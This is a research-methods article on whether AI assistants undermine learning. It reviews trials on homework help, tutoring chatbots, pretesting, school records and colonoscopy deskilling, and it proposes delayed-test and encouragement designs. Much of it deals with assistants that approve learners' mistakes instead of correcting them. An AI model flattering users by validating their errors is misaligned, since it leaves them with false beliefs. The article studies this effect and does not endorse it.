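Students with the button improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, and those without it improved by 64%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that a gap remained weeks after the training ended. Students with the button went from asking for help about five times per game in the first week to 11 times in the last, even though they knew that relying on it was bad for them. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using the button made training feel less rewarding.

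Practicing less probably explains only part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%, well above the 30% that students with the button achieved. This estimate is rough because improvement may not be proportional to practice.

The main comparison should include every student, with the number of games reported separately. Comparing only students who played the same number of games, to remove the effect of practice, would repeat the mistake in the first fractions experiment. The button affected how many games students played, so those who had it and still played a lot were probably keener than those who played as much without it.

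### Trials that found gains or no loss

Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, November 2026) reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Many of the rest were not designed to, but even among the 201 experiments and similar comparisons in the latest batch, only 32 met the review's standard. The criteria included whether the make-up of the groups had changed after assignment. An AI model did most of the initial screening, so the review may have missed some good studies.

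Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when it did the work for them, but neither use had consistent effects. Schwartz (2026), who covered the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, also stresses that almost all the findings came with caveats.

Several of the 52 papers found gains on unaided tests. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Anand and Idan in which 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, spent three days studying how AI systems work. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than those with other resources. Contractor and Reyes found the same among 211 undergraduates who learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it. In a trial by Fischer and colleagues, 334 German students studied economics for 25 minutes, and those with a chatbot scored higher than those with only a textbook. Students who could use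 the chatbot from the start also did better than those who had to wait ten minutes, whereas in Turkey unrestricted access had done the most damage.

The results may differ because of what the assistant replaced. In all three trials, students were learning something new, and the assistant could explain it to them. In the Turkish school, a teacher had already explained the topic and pupils were supposed to be practising it, so a chatbot that solved the problems took away the practice. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by comparing the two situations in a single experiment.

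*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an older trial of hints, in which 274 people practised maths. The learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help. This 17% measures improvement during the experiment and is separate from the 17% figures mentioned earlier.

Other trials found no clear difference. Walker and colleagues report that Lehmann and colleagues found no overall effect when students could use ChatGPT freely while learning Python. The students covered more topics but understood them less well, and the two effects offset each other. Henze and colleagues found no significant difference in learning between a chatbot and Excel among 50 student teachers analysing physics data. With so few people, chance alone could easily produce a gap of half a standard deviation. The trial would probably have missed a loss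 as large as the one in the second fractions experiment, so it is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

Pooling poor studies doesn't fix their flaws, so one carefully run trial that answers the right question is more useful than their average. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of published meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 reached favourable conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws in them.

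### Randomizing only the reply to an error

The trials that found learning losses varied whether people were given answers, but not whether the assistant agreed with answers people had worked out themselves. In the fractions experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, whichever group they were in. In the Turkish trial, most pupils who used GPT Base began by pasting in the question or asking for the answer, so the chatbot seldom had a chance to agree with a pupil's mistake.

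The closest precedent in the Stanford review for an experiment on validation is a trial by Cao and colleagues. They gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on the same tasks and varied only how it was delivered. Some students got the answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement, prompts and hints first and the answer later. Students who got the answer immediately did better on the test afterwards, although the others found their feedback more encouraging. Both groups were eventually shown the right answer, but an experiment on validation needs a group that is never told about the error.

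Researchers could test the effect of agreement by varying only two of GPT Tutor's instructions, which told the chatbot to say whether a pupil's answer was right and to explain any mistake. They would randomly assign pupils to a version that points out mistakes or one that approves them. Both versions would confirm correct answers, give the same hints and refuse to hand over solutions. Practice in the Turkish experiment counted towards pupils' grades, which would make approving their mistakes unfair. Researchers should therefore use ungraded work and correct the mistakes before pupils need the material.

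The p-value experiment described earlier already randomizes only the assistant's reply to the 4% belief. Researchers should make all exclusions before assigning anyone to a group, and close the assistant for everyone at the same point. They should also have the assistant explain another topic to both groups, such as the difference between a mean and a median, and include questions on it in the unaided test.

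Suppose 70% of the corrected students and 10% of the approved students get the p-value questions right, while about 80% of both groups correctly answer the questions on the other topic, averages. The effect of missing the correction is then 60 percentage points, at least on the day. If the approved students also did worse on averages, something besides the correction must have differed between the groups. For example, the approved students might have stopped paying attention after hearing that their work was fine.

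The assistant must not do the students' writing for them, or the experiment will again mix giving answers with validation. It also must not accidentally define a p-value correctly for a student whose sentence it has just approved, which could happen if the student asks and the model's instructions are loose. Researchers should therefore write the key passages in advance.

A correction tells students that they are wrong and gives them the right definition. To separate these two effects, researchers could add a group whose assistant explains the right definition without commenting on the student's sentence. If these students do as well as the corrected ones, they needed only the definition. If they do worse, some probably read the definition without noticing that it contradicted what they had written.

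Students whose work the assistant approves will probably finish sooner, since it gives them nothing to fix. Researchers should record how long students take but not adjust the main result for it, because stopping early is one way approval prevents learning.

With students who hold several misconceptions, researchers could instead randomize each error separately, so that the assistant corrects some of a student's mistakes and approves others. This would need fewer people, because each student's corrected errors can be compared with their approved ones. But a student who has just been corrected on one error may start to doubt the ones the assistant approved. The measured loss would then be smaller than the loss from an assistant that approves everything.

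## Testing people later on new problems

In the p-value experiment described above, 70% of the corrected students and 10% of the approved students answered correctly that day. But they will need to understand p-values when they write their next paper, which may be months away. By then the 60-point gap may have grown, or it may have shrunk because the corrected students have forgotten the explanation or the others have come across it elsewhere. One way of learning can even lead to better scores than another on a test after five minutes and worse scores on a test after a week.

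Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 undergraduates each read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember of the other. Those who took the final test five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had tested themselves on. Those who came back after two days recalled more of the passage they had tested themselves on (68%, against 54% for the reread one), as did those who came back after a week (56% against 42%). Nobody had told the students what they got wrong in their self-tests, so feedback can't explain the benefit.

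A second experiment, with 180 students, varied how much of the practice was self-testing.

| Practice | Average number of readings | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Three periods of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| One period of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only reread were also the most confident that they would remember the passage in a week.

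A same-day test can therefore overstate or understate the loss from validation. It overstates the loss if corrected students are repeating a sentence that the assistant wrote minutes earlier and will soon forget. It can understate the loss if the assistant says the 4% sentence is wrong and asks students to work out why, because many may be confused that day, but those who find the reason may remember it for longer. Researchers who try out several wordings of a correction before the main experiment should compare them on a delayed test, or they may pick the one whose effect fades fastest.

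Corbett and Tangen tested people's misconceptions about psychology three times after the chat. Immediately afterwards, people whose misconception Claude had argued against rated it 33 points lower than people who had chatted about something else. The gap shrank to 27 points after ten days and 18 after two months. Only about a third of the narrowing came from corrected people drifting back towards their old belief (from 52 to 57). The rest came from the comparison group, whose average rating fell from 85 to 75. On the first day, people probably remembered the rating they had just given and stuck to it, which made the correction look more effective than it was.

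### When to test, and on what

The delay before the test should roughly match the time until people will need the knowledge. Trattner, whose framework concerns what people retain after using AI to check claims, suggests 7 to 14 days, with longer follow-ups if the tool is for repeated professional or educational use. A week is long enough to reveal the kind of reversal that Roediger and Karpicke found, but a test at one week is weak evidence of what people will know in a year. The choice of delay can change a study's conclusion. Corbett and Tangen also had a group who read a textbook passage about their misconception. The chat with Claude beat the passage by 12 points at ten days but by only 8 at two months, and the 8-point difference could have been chance.

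Researchers also have to decide how different the new questions should be from the original. *Near* transfer means applying the same reasoning to a very similar problem, such as another sentence about a p-value, while *far* transfer means applying it in a different subject. Repeating the original question shows whether the correction lasted, but students can remember the answer without understanding it.

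Corbett and Tangen also asked people about the other 15 misconceptions, and the correction did not reduce belief in those. This isn't surprising, since learning that people use more than 10% of their brains doesn't help anyone judge whether liars give themselves away through body language. To test transfer, researchers need problems that share a rule.

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) shows how to build such problems. In one practice problem, a trial finds that a sports drink helps trained athletes, and the claim is that it helps adults who don't exercise regularly. The trial doesn't settle the claim, because it studied the wrong people. Months later, the test asks about a reading app for adults learning a second language, but researchers have tried the app only on children. Remembering that the claim about the drink was unproven doesn't help someone answer this, but having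 learned to ask who was in the trial does. The rest of the evidence is sound, so the answer depends only on whether the researchers studied the right people. Trattner has simulated this experiment but not yet run it with people.

The test question shouldn't mention the rule, since part of the skill is noticing that the rule applies. Trattner cites earlier research showing that people seldom notice this unprompted, so a student who fails a far-transfer question may still have learned something from the correction. But far transfer is possible. Trattner also cites studies in which school lessons and a podcast on how to assess claims about medical treatments still helped people a year later.

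### Keeping the later test fair

If everyone answers one set of questions on the day and another two weeks later, a fall in scores could mean that they forgot or that the second set was harder. Researchers can avoid this by writing two matched sets and giving half of each group set A first and the other half set B first. They need this rotation to tell whether either group forgot or improved, but not to compare corrected with approved students on the same day, because both groups face the same questions.

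Before an unaided test, researchers need to decide whether people may use notes, textbooks or a search engine. A closed-book test measures what students remember about p-values, while an open-book test also measures whether they think to look them up. Students whose wrong definition was confirmed by an assistant might do especially badly on the open-book version, because they have no reason to check it. Allowing web search can also give people AI help, since search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) turned off Google's AI features and blocked the main AI sites for their comparison group to prevent this.

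Testing students on the same day can also change their results on the later test. Roediger and Karpicke's students remembered more because they had tested themselves, even without feedback. In the p-value experiment, students whom the assistant had corrected would use an immediate test to practice recalling the right definition, while those it had agreed with would practice recalling the wrong one. This might widen the gap between the groups, although Trattner warns that an extra test could also narrow or reverse it.

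Trattner's solution is to randomly assign some people in each group to skip the first test. Suppose 400 students take part, 200 with each assistant, and half of each group skip it. If the gap between the two groups two weeks later is 30 points among students who took the first test and 20 among those who didn't, the 20-point gap better reflects ordinary life, where people aren't tested after a chat. But each estimate then uses half as many students, so a small study might do better to drop the first test altogether.

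What people do at home is the hardest thing to control. Contractor and Reyes avoided this problem by bringing students back to a supervised room about a week after they studied a technical topic with or without AI. The students didn't know they would face another test. Only 5% had looked up anything more about the topic, and none reported studying it.

Some students cheated on the first day's test even though they were supervised. Students who had access to AI while studying were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules on that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking accounted for about a fifth of the AI group's advantage. They found no violations in the second session, so the delayed test scores were less affected by cheating.

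Researchers who can't bring people back in person could set short time limits, record when participants leave the page or paste text, and ask afterwards whether they had help, telling them that the answer won't affect their pay. They could also invite a random sample to take the test under supervision. If the gap between the groups' scores is about the same under supervision as at home, outside help probably didn't distort it.

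A correction may make some students curious enough to read about the topic between the two sessions, and approval may stop others from doing so. Both are part of the effect, so researchers should record this reading but shouldn't treat it as cheating on the test or exclude anyone for it.

### Learning from the assistant and doing better with it

Trattner's framework distinguishes the delayed effect of earlier practice (the Epistemic Transfer Effect) from the availability effect (the Tool-Removal Cost). Researchers often confuse the two. Despite its name, the Tool-Removal Cost doesn't measure any loss of skill.

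Let *L(c)* be the average score people would get on a later unaided test if they had all practised under condition *c*, and *L(k)* the average if they had all practised under a comparison condition *k*. Then:

*delayed effect = L(c) − L(k)*

Let *N(c, with)* and *N(c, without)* be the average scores that people who practised under *c* would get on new problems now, with and without the assistant. Then:

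*availability effect = N(c, with) − N(c, without)*

To measure the delayed effect, researchers vary how people practice and later give everyone the same test, with the same questions, timing and permitted resources. To measure the availability effect, they keep the practice the same and vary whether people have the assistant during the test.

Trattner gives an invented example in which people score 70% on the delayed test after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The delayed effect is zero compared with practising alone and 10 points compared with not practising, so people learned as much with the AI as they would have without it. The availability effect in this example is 20 points, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that people had become dependent on the tool.

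Validation can make the two diverge in a more misleading way. These are invented results for the p-value question.

| Share who answer correctly | Approving assistant | Correcting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| On the day, with the assistant | 10% | 95% |
| On the day, without it | 10% | 70% |
| Two weeks later, without it | 10% | 40% |

The availability effect, which is how far scores fall when students lose the assistant, is zero for the approving assistant, because students who ask it to check a wrong answer keep that answer. It is 25 points for the correcting assistant. The delayed effect of correction compared with approval is 30 points. A school that compared the assistants only by the availability effect would choose the approving one, even though students learned nothing from it.

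Trattner also reports on a study designed to measure both kinds of effect. The researchers randomly assigned 552 adults in the United States to practise on ten health claims in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's verdict first, another had to look at the evidence and judge each claim before seeing the verdict, and a third practised with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned and judged 16 new claims, using cards that showed the evidence but no AI verdict.

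To measure the assistant's effect on accuracy, the researchers had both AI groups judge eight more claims in the first session, four with the assistant and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the group that had practised with the verdict first, and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the group that had practised with the evidence first.

These falls of 19 and 28 points don't isolate the effect of having the assistant, because everyone had it for the early claims and nobody had it for the later ones. People may have been tired by the fifth claim, or they may have learned something from the first four. If tiredness lowered accuracy by 6 points, removing the assistant accounted for only 13 of the 19. If practice raised accuracy by 6 points, removing the assistant lowered it by 25. The researchers shuffled the claims, which kept the harder ones from clustering early or late, but this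 didn't separate the assistant's effect from the effect of order. They could have randomized whether the assistant was available for each claim. They could also have compared people with and without it on the first of these claims, when nothing could have carried over from earlier ones.

The delayed test was also inconclusive. The odds of a correct judgment were about 21% lower for people who had practised with the evidence first than for those who had seen the verdict first, but the margin of error just included no difference. It was also too wide to rule out a difference of more than five percentage points. Because every group had practised, the study can't show whether anyone learned anything. The assistant's verdicts were always correct, so the results don't show how validation affects learning.

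### What delayed tests have found

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with access to AI scored 7.2 points higher than those without it on the first day and 3.9 points higher a week later. The second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and so could the apparent fall between the two. The advantage shrank less in standard deviations, from 0.28 to 0.21, probably because the first test had five questions and the second had ten. Luck affects scores more on a short test, which spreads them out and makes the same number of points a smaller share of a standard deviation. Using tests of the same length or comparing results in points would therefore give a better measure of how much of a gain has survived.

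They also report that the gains faded for students who had AI write for them and lasted for those who used it as a tutor. This is weak evidence because students chose how to use AI, and only 9% of users relied on it mainly to do the work.

Bergh and Vassar gave 59 first-year programming students up to 30 minutes for three C programming tasks, using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55. The students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for the others. But on a quiz about the work straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 0.41 out of 1 and the web search group scored 0.53. On the same quiz 48 hours later, the scores were 0.39 and 0.52.

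The unchanged gap suggests that the ChatGPT group took in less at first but forgot no faster. But everyone answered the same ten questions both times, so the first quiz may have helped both groups remember. Many questions were also about the students' own programs. One asked them to recall a line of their code, which is hard for somebody who pasted it in. The quiz therefore measured memory of the session more than the ability to write a new program. The ChatGPT group may also have remembered less simply because they spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24.

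Like most of the same-session trials, this one mixes students who took answers from the AI with students who used it in other ways. Of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, and 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. ChatGPT could approve a mistake only for those 14. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with beginners learning Python, in which AI improved coding performance but had no significant effect on test scores straight afterwards or a week later.

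A correction can fix people's answer to one question without teaching them to answer new ones. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, people judged whether four news items with pictures were real or AI-generated. They discussed each item with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and judged it again. Then they judged new items alone. The chatbot confirmed right answers and argued against wrong ones, and people who had started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations.

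People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points after they discussed an item. But their accuracy on new items, tested right after they used the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the drop was on fake items.

The evidence that people lost skill is weak. All 67 people in the analysis used the chatbot, so the study can't show how their accuracy would have changed without it. By the third 40-minute session, people may also have been bored or relying on the chatbot they had just used. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week four than at the beginning of the study, with a margin of error running from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues therefore found no sign that people had learned to spot fakes, but they did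 not show that the chatbot had made people worse at it.

*Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) has the longest gap between a first and a final test of the studies in this group. In *pretesting*, students attempt questions before being taught the material, which tends to help them learn it afterwards. Akgun and Toker studied 89 students on an applied statistics course who were learning multiple regression, a method for predicting one quantity from several others. An AI model questioned all the students about the topic without giving them solutions. They then received the same teaching and took a test.

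The researchers randomly assigned the students to three kinds of practice over the next seven weeks. One group answered questions that the AI adapted to their earlier answers, and received feedback. Another answered a fixed set of questions without feedback, and a third asked the AI whatever they liked. On the final test, the first group averaged 78.2 out of 100, the second 74.6 and the third 67.3. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant.

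Every student had the pretesting, so the experiment can't show whether the benefits of pretesting lasted. It compares three ways of practising afterwards. That practice was spread over the seven weeks, so students hadn't gone seven weeks without help before the final test. The comparison closest to missed correction is between the adapted questions with feedback and the fixed questions without it. These groups differed by 3.6 points, which could easily have been chance, but with 27 and 28 students in them, the experiment could have missed a much larger true difference. The tests may also have been too imprecise, because students' scores on the first barely predicted their scores on the last.

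### The trial that nobody has published

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to have an error approved or corrected and then tested them without help days or weeks later. *Invisible Saboteurs* had no delayed test, and the three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did not test knowledge. Corbett and Tangen tested knowledge after a delay, but they had no group whose misconception the assistant approved.

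Corbett and Tangen's results still allow a rough guess at the effect of approval, though only an experiment that includes approval can measure it. Two months after the conversations, people who had been corrected believed the misconception about 20 points less than people who had an unrelated chat, after adjusting for their initial ratings. If approval leaves a misconception about as strong as an unrelated chat does, people who got approval would also believe it about 20 points more than people who got that correction. The difference would be larger if approval stopped the belief from fading by itself, and smaller if an ordinary assistant's correction was less thorough than Claude's three rounds of argument.

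### A delayed test for the p-value experiment

Two weeks after the chat, students could judge three pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence would make the error and the other would describe the same numbers correctly.

| Question | Wrong sentence | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The same claim: a study reports p = 0.04 | "There is a 4% chance that this finding is a fluke." | "If chance alone were at work, a result at least this large would turn up 4% of the time." |
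| A new claim of the same kind: a trial of a sleeping pill reports p = 0.01 | "There is a 99% chance that the pill works." | "If the pill did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up in 1% of such trials." |
| A related error in another field: a suspect matches a trace from a crime scene, as 1 in 1,000 innocent people would | "There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the suspect is innocent." | "An innocent person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching." |

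The court question involves the same confusion as the 4% belief. Here, the mistake is to treat the chance of seeing the evidence if somebody is innocent as the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. If 100,000 innocent people could have left the trace, about 100 of them would match, so a match alone is weak evidence against any one person.

Students should judge the sentences one at a time, in mixed order, and get credit for a pair only if they reject the wrong sentence and accept the correct one. Trattner's design likewise includes claims people should accept, because practice can make people more suspicious without making them better judges. A student who has only learned to distrust every sentence about p-values would get no pairs right, while someone guessing at random would get a quarter of them right.

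The two court sentences should come first, since the p-value sentences might remind students of the distinction. Researchers could write a second version of each pair, for example by replacing the sleeping pill with a fertiliser, and rotate the versions between the immediate and delayed tests. The delayed test should also include the questions about means and medians from the same-day test.

Researchers should report the three pairs separately. Suppose 40% of corrected students get the original claim right, 30% get the sleeping pill right and 12% get the court case right, compared with 10% of approved students on each. The correction has then taught some students how to read a p-value, but there is little sign that they recognise the same mistake elsewhere. If the gap appeared only on the original claim, the corrected students would probably have remembered the assistant's answer without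 understanding it. The sleeping pill is the best choice for the main result because students can't answer by repeating what the assistant told them, and they don't have to recognise the error in an unfamiliar field.

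## Measuring the loss in ordinary use

In the experiments described so far, researchers assigned each person an assistant. Often they can't do this, because most students and office workers already have an assistant and will keep using it, and few volunteers would stay in a study for the months or years that a loss may take to appear. Three other designs can estimate the loss in ordinary use, but each depends on an assumption that researchers can only partly check.

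### Comparing changes over time

Suppose a university has set the same statistics exam questions for years. Some test for mistakes that popular assistants usually approve, and others for mistakes they usually correct. A researcher could sort the questions by showing each mistake to several assistants many times. These are invented results from before and after students began using AI.

| Questions on mistakes that assistants | Right answers before | Right answers after | Change |
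|---|---|---|---|
| usually approve | 50% | 47% | −3 points |
| usually correct | 55% | 60% | +5 points |

The two changes differ by 8 points, which is the estimated loss. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It removes the effect of anything that changed results on both kinds of question equally, such as a better lecturer, and of any constant difference in difficulty between them. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without AI the results on both kinds would have changed by the same amount. This assumption is doubtful here because assistants may approve the same mistakes that websites repeat, and those mistakes could have been spreading even without AI.

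Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* on records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading and manipulating a plot on the page. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

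Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent practising word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who probably have less freedom to use AI. On a placement test that colleges use to assign students to maths courses, time on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems when nobody supervised the test. The relative time didn't change when the test was supervised, so students had not simply become faster at word problems.

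Rismanchian and colleagues measured learning with students' second attempt at the ALEKS placement test, made after a chance to practise. ALEKS chooses most questions according to a student's earlier answers, so the researchers kept only the one question in 30 that it chooses independently of those answers. This left 6,698 proctored answers to 66 questions. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to the odds for a graph problem.

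Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 80% of students used to get a question right, the odds were 4 to 1. A 25% fall in the odds makes them 3 to 1, so 75% would now get it right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* gives the fall as from about 80% to about 60%, which would be a 63% fall in the odds. The margin of error on the 25% runs from 2% to 44%, so the loss on that question could be anything from almost nothing to 11 percentage points.

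On unproctored tests, the same calculation gives an 85% rise in the odds of a correct answer. Rismanchian and colleagues say they can think of no explanation other than AI for a fall on proctored tests and a rise on unproctored ones. The rise is good evidence that students used AI during unproctored tests, but the fall could have a separate cause. For example, if students had become worse at reading, they would have lost marks on word problems but not on graph problems, and using AI would have hidden this on unproctored tests.

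The drop in practice time makes AI the more likely cause, although the practice records and the test answers come from different groups of students, and the researchers never observed anyone using AI. The test answers also start in the middle of 2020, little more than two years before ChatGPT. The researchers found no sign that results on the two kinds of problem were already diverging, but with so few answers they could have missed it. Newer AI systems can also read graphs and operate web pages, so students can increasingly hand over the graph problems too, which would make the estimate too small.

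### Pupils who started using AI at different times

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, compared pupils instead of problems, using 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China. A survey in June 2025 asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then. For pupils who started in a given month, the researchers compared the change in their marks since the month before they started with the change over the same period among pupils who never started.

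Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and each assignment took about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their marks on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. On the high-school and college entrance exams, the loss averaged about 7%. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, it was 24% on the high-school exam and 18% on the college exam. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies underestimate the long-run loss. This is plausible, since entrance exams cover several years of work, but few pupils had used AI for that long. Because pupils take each entrance exam only once, the researchers also couldn't check whether scores were already following different trends before pupils started using AI.

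The parallel-trends assumption would fail if something else changed in pupils' lives when they started using AI. For example, a pupil who has lost interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. The monthly marks of users and non-users moved together until the users started, but that can't rule out a change that came at the same time. The researchers have stronger evidence that marks rarely fell this far without AI, since only five non-users lost more than 20% within six months. Few pupils used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if many had been losing interest for other reasons, some large falls should have appeared among non-users then. Such events are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss.

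The dates when pupils started using AI are less reliable. Some pupils had to remember a month more than two years earlier, and if a pupil mistakenly dated the start to when their marks fell, AI would look like the cause. Teachers told pupils to check the registration dates in their apps, but the researchers don't know how many did.

The loss is also surprisingly large. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 22% fall in maths is close to the 17% in the Turkish experiment with GPT Base. In standard deviations, however, it is more than four times as large (0.84 compared with 0.19). The time saved on homework was only 5–6% of the pupils' total study time. The researchers suggest that pupils learn more per hour from homework than from other study, and that these pupils probably also used AI for other schoolwork.

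Pupils who said they used AI for at least five hours a week lost 30%, and those who used it for an hour or less lost 5%. Using AI more may do more harm. But these pupils chose how they used it, as people did in the fractions experiment, and those who had given up on studying may have used it more.

About a fifth of established users still spent as long on homework as some non-users did, and their exam marks were similar to those of non-users who spent the same time. This may not show that validation does little harm to learning, even if these pupils did their own work and asked AI to check it. Their homework marks were higher than those of the non-users, so the assistant had probably been correcting their mistakes more often than approving them. Without the chats, researchers can't tell how the pupils used the assistant or how it responded.

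### Before and after AI arrived in the clinic

The simplest design measures one group twice, with no comparison group. It assumes that nothing else affecting the result changed between the two measurements. The colonoscopy figures mentioned at the start come from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which used this design.

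Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

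Several other things changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients were also slightly younger, which makes growths less likely, but more of them were men, which makes growths more likely. The fall was about as large after adjusting for age and sex, but the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

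Regression to the mean may also have contributed. The clinic with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12 points. If its first three months were unusually good by chance, its rate would have dropped even without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the season as another possible explanation, since the study compared autumn with winter.

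The results on days with AI also suggest that something besides lost skill was involved. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. That gain would have raised the original 28.4% to about 36%. Instead, doctors with AI found growths in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. The doctors may have lost skill and gained little from this AI, or the later patients may have had fewer growths to find.

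Comparing these clinics with others that didn't introduce AI would have helped to separate these explanations. If the detection rate at similar clinics without AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, AI could account for only 2 points of the 6-point drop.

The study provoked several letters. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), writing under the same title, accepted that a change had occurred but described it as *skill reallocation*. They argued that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others. They considered this unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails, and recommended regular practice with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

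A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
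|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change after AI use in either group of doctors. But this trial also lacked a comparison group, and the less experienced doctors would probably have improved with practice, which could hide a loss from AI. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The two studies also don't clearly contradict each other, because their ranges overlap. The estimated fall in the odds of finding a growth was between 11% and 47% in Poland, while the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

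A before-and-after comparison is even less suited to measuring missed correction. As in the p-value example, a user whose mistake the assistant approves is wrong both before and after, so the comparison shows no change.

### Randomizing encouragement

A researcher who can't decide who gets an assistant may still be able to randomize something that changes how people use it, such as a price, a reminder or a suggested prompt. This is called an *encouragement design*. Suppose an assistant offers a random half of 2,000 students a ready-made request to add to their drafts: "Tell me if anything here is wrong." With the offer, the assistant approves a mistake for 50% of students instead of 70%. On an unaided test two months later, the students who got the offer average 61 marks out of 100 and the others average 60.

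One mark seems small, but most students' exposure to approval didn't change. Among every 1,000 students, the groups would look like this.

| Students | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | mistake approved | mistake approved |
| 300 | no mistake approved | no mistake approved |
| 200 | mistake approved | no mistake approved |

If the offer affects learning only by preventing approval, the first two groups score the same with or without it. The whole gain, 1,000 students times 1 mark, must come from the 200 in the last row, who therefore gained 5 marks each on average. The general formula divides the difference in scores by the difference in exposure:

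*effect on those whose exposure changed = (61 − 60) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 1 / 0.20 = 5 marks*

The result applies only to those 200 students. The 500 who had a mistake approved either way might have gained more or less from a correction.

The weakest part of this design is the assumption that the offer affects scores only through exposure. A student who sees "Tell me if anything here is wrong" might reread the draft more carefully and learn something without the assistant's help. If this raises the average score of students who get the offer by half a mark, only the other half mark comes from avoiding approval, and the true effect is 2.5 marks instead of 5. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any such error by five, along with the chance error in the test scores. A change that users don't notice is therefore better than a message that tells them to be careful.

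The formula also assumes that nobody has a mistake approved because of the offer. Suppose the offer prevents approval for 25% of students, who gain 4 marks each, and causes it for another 5%, who lose nothing. Exposure still falls by 20 percentage points and the average rises by 1 mark, so the formula gives 5 marks, although no student gains more than 4.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, randomized the price of help, though they did not use this formula. Participants solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money. Each AI hint gave the correct position of one object. A hint cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another, while a third group had no AI.

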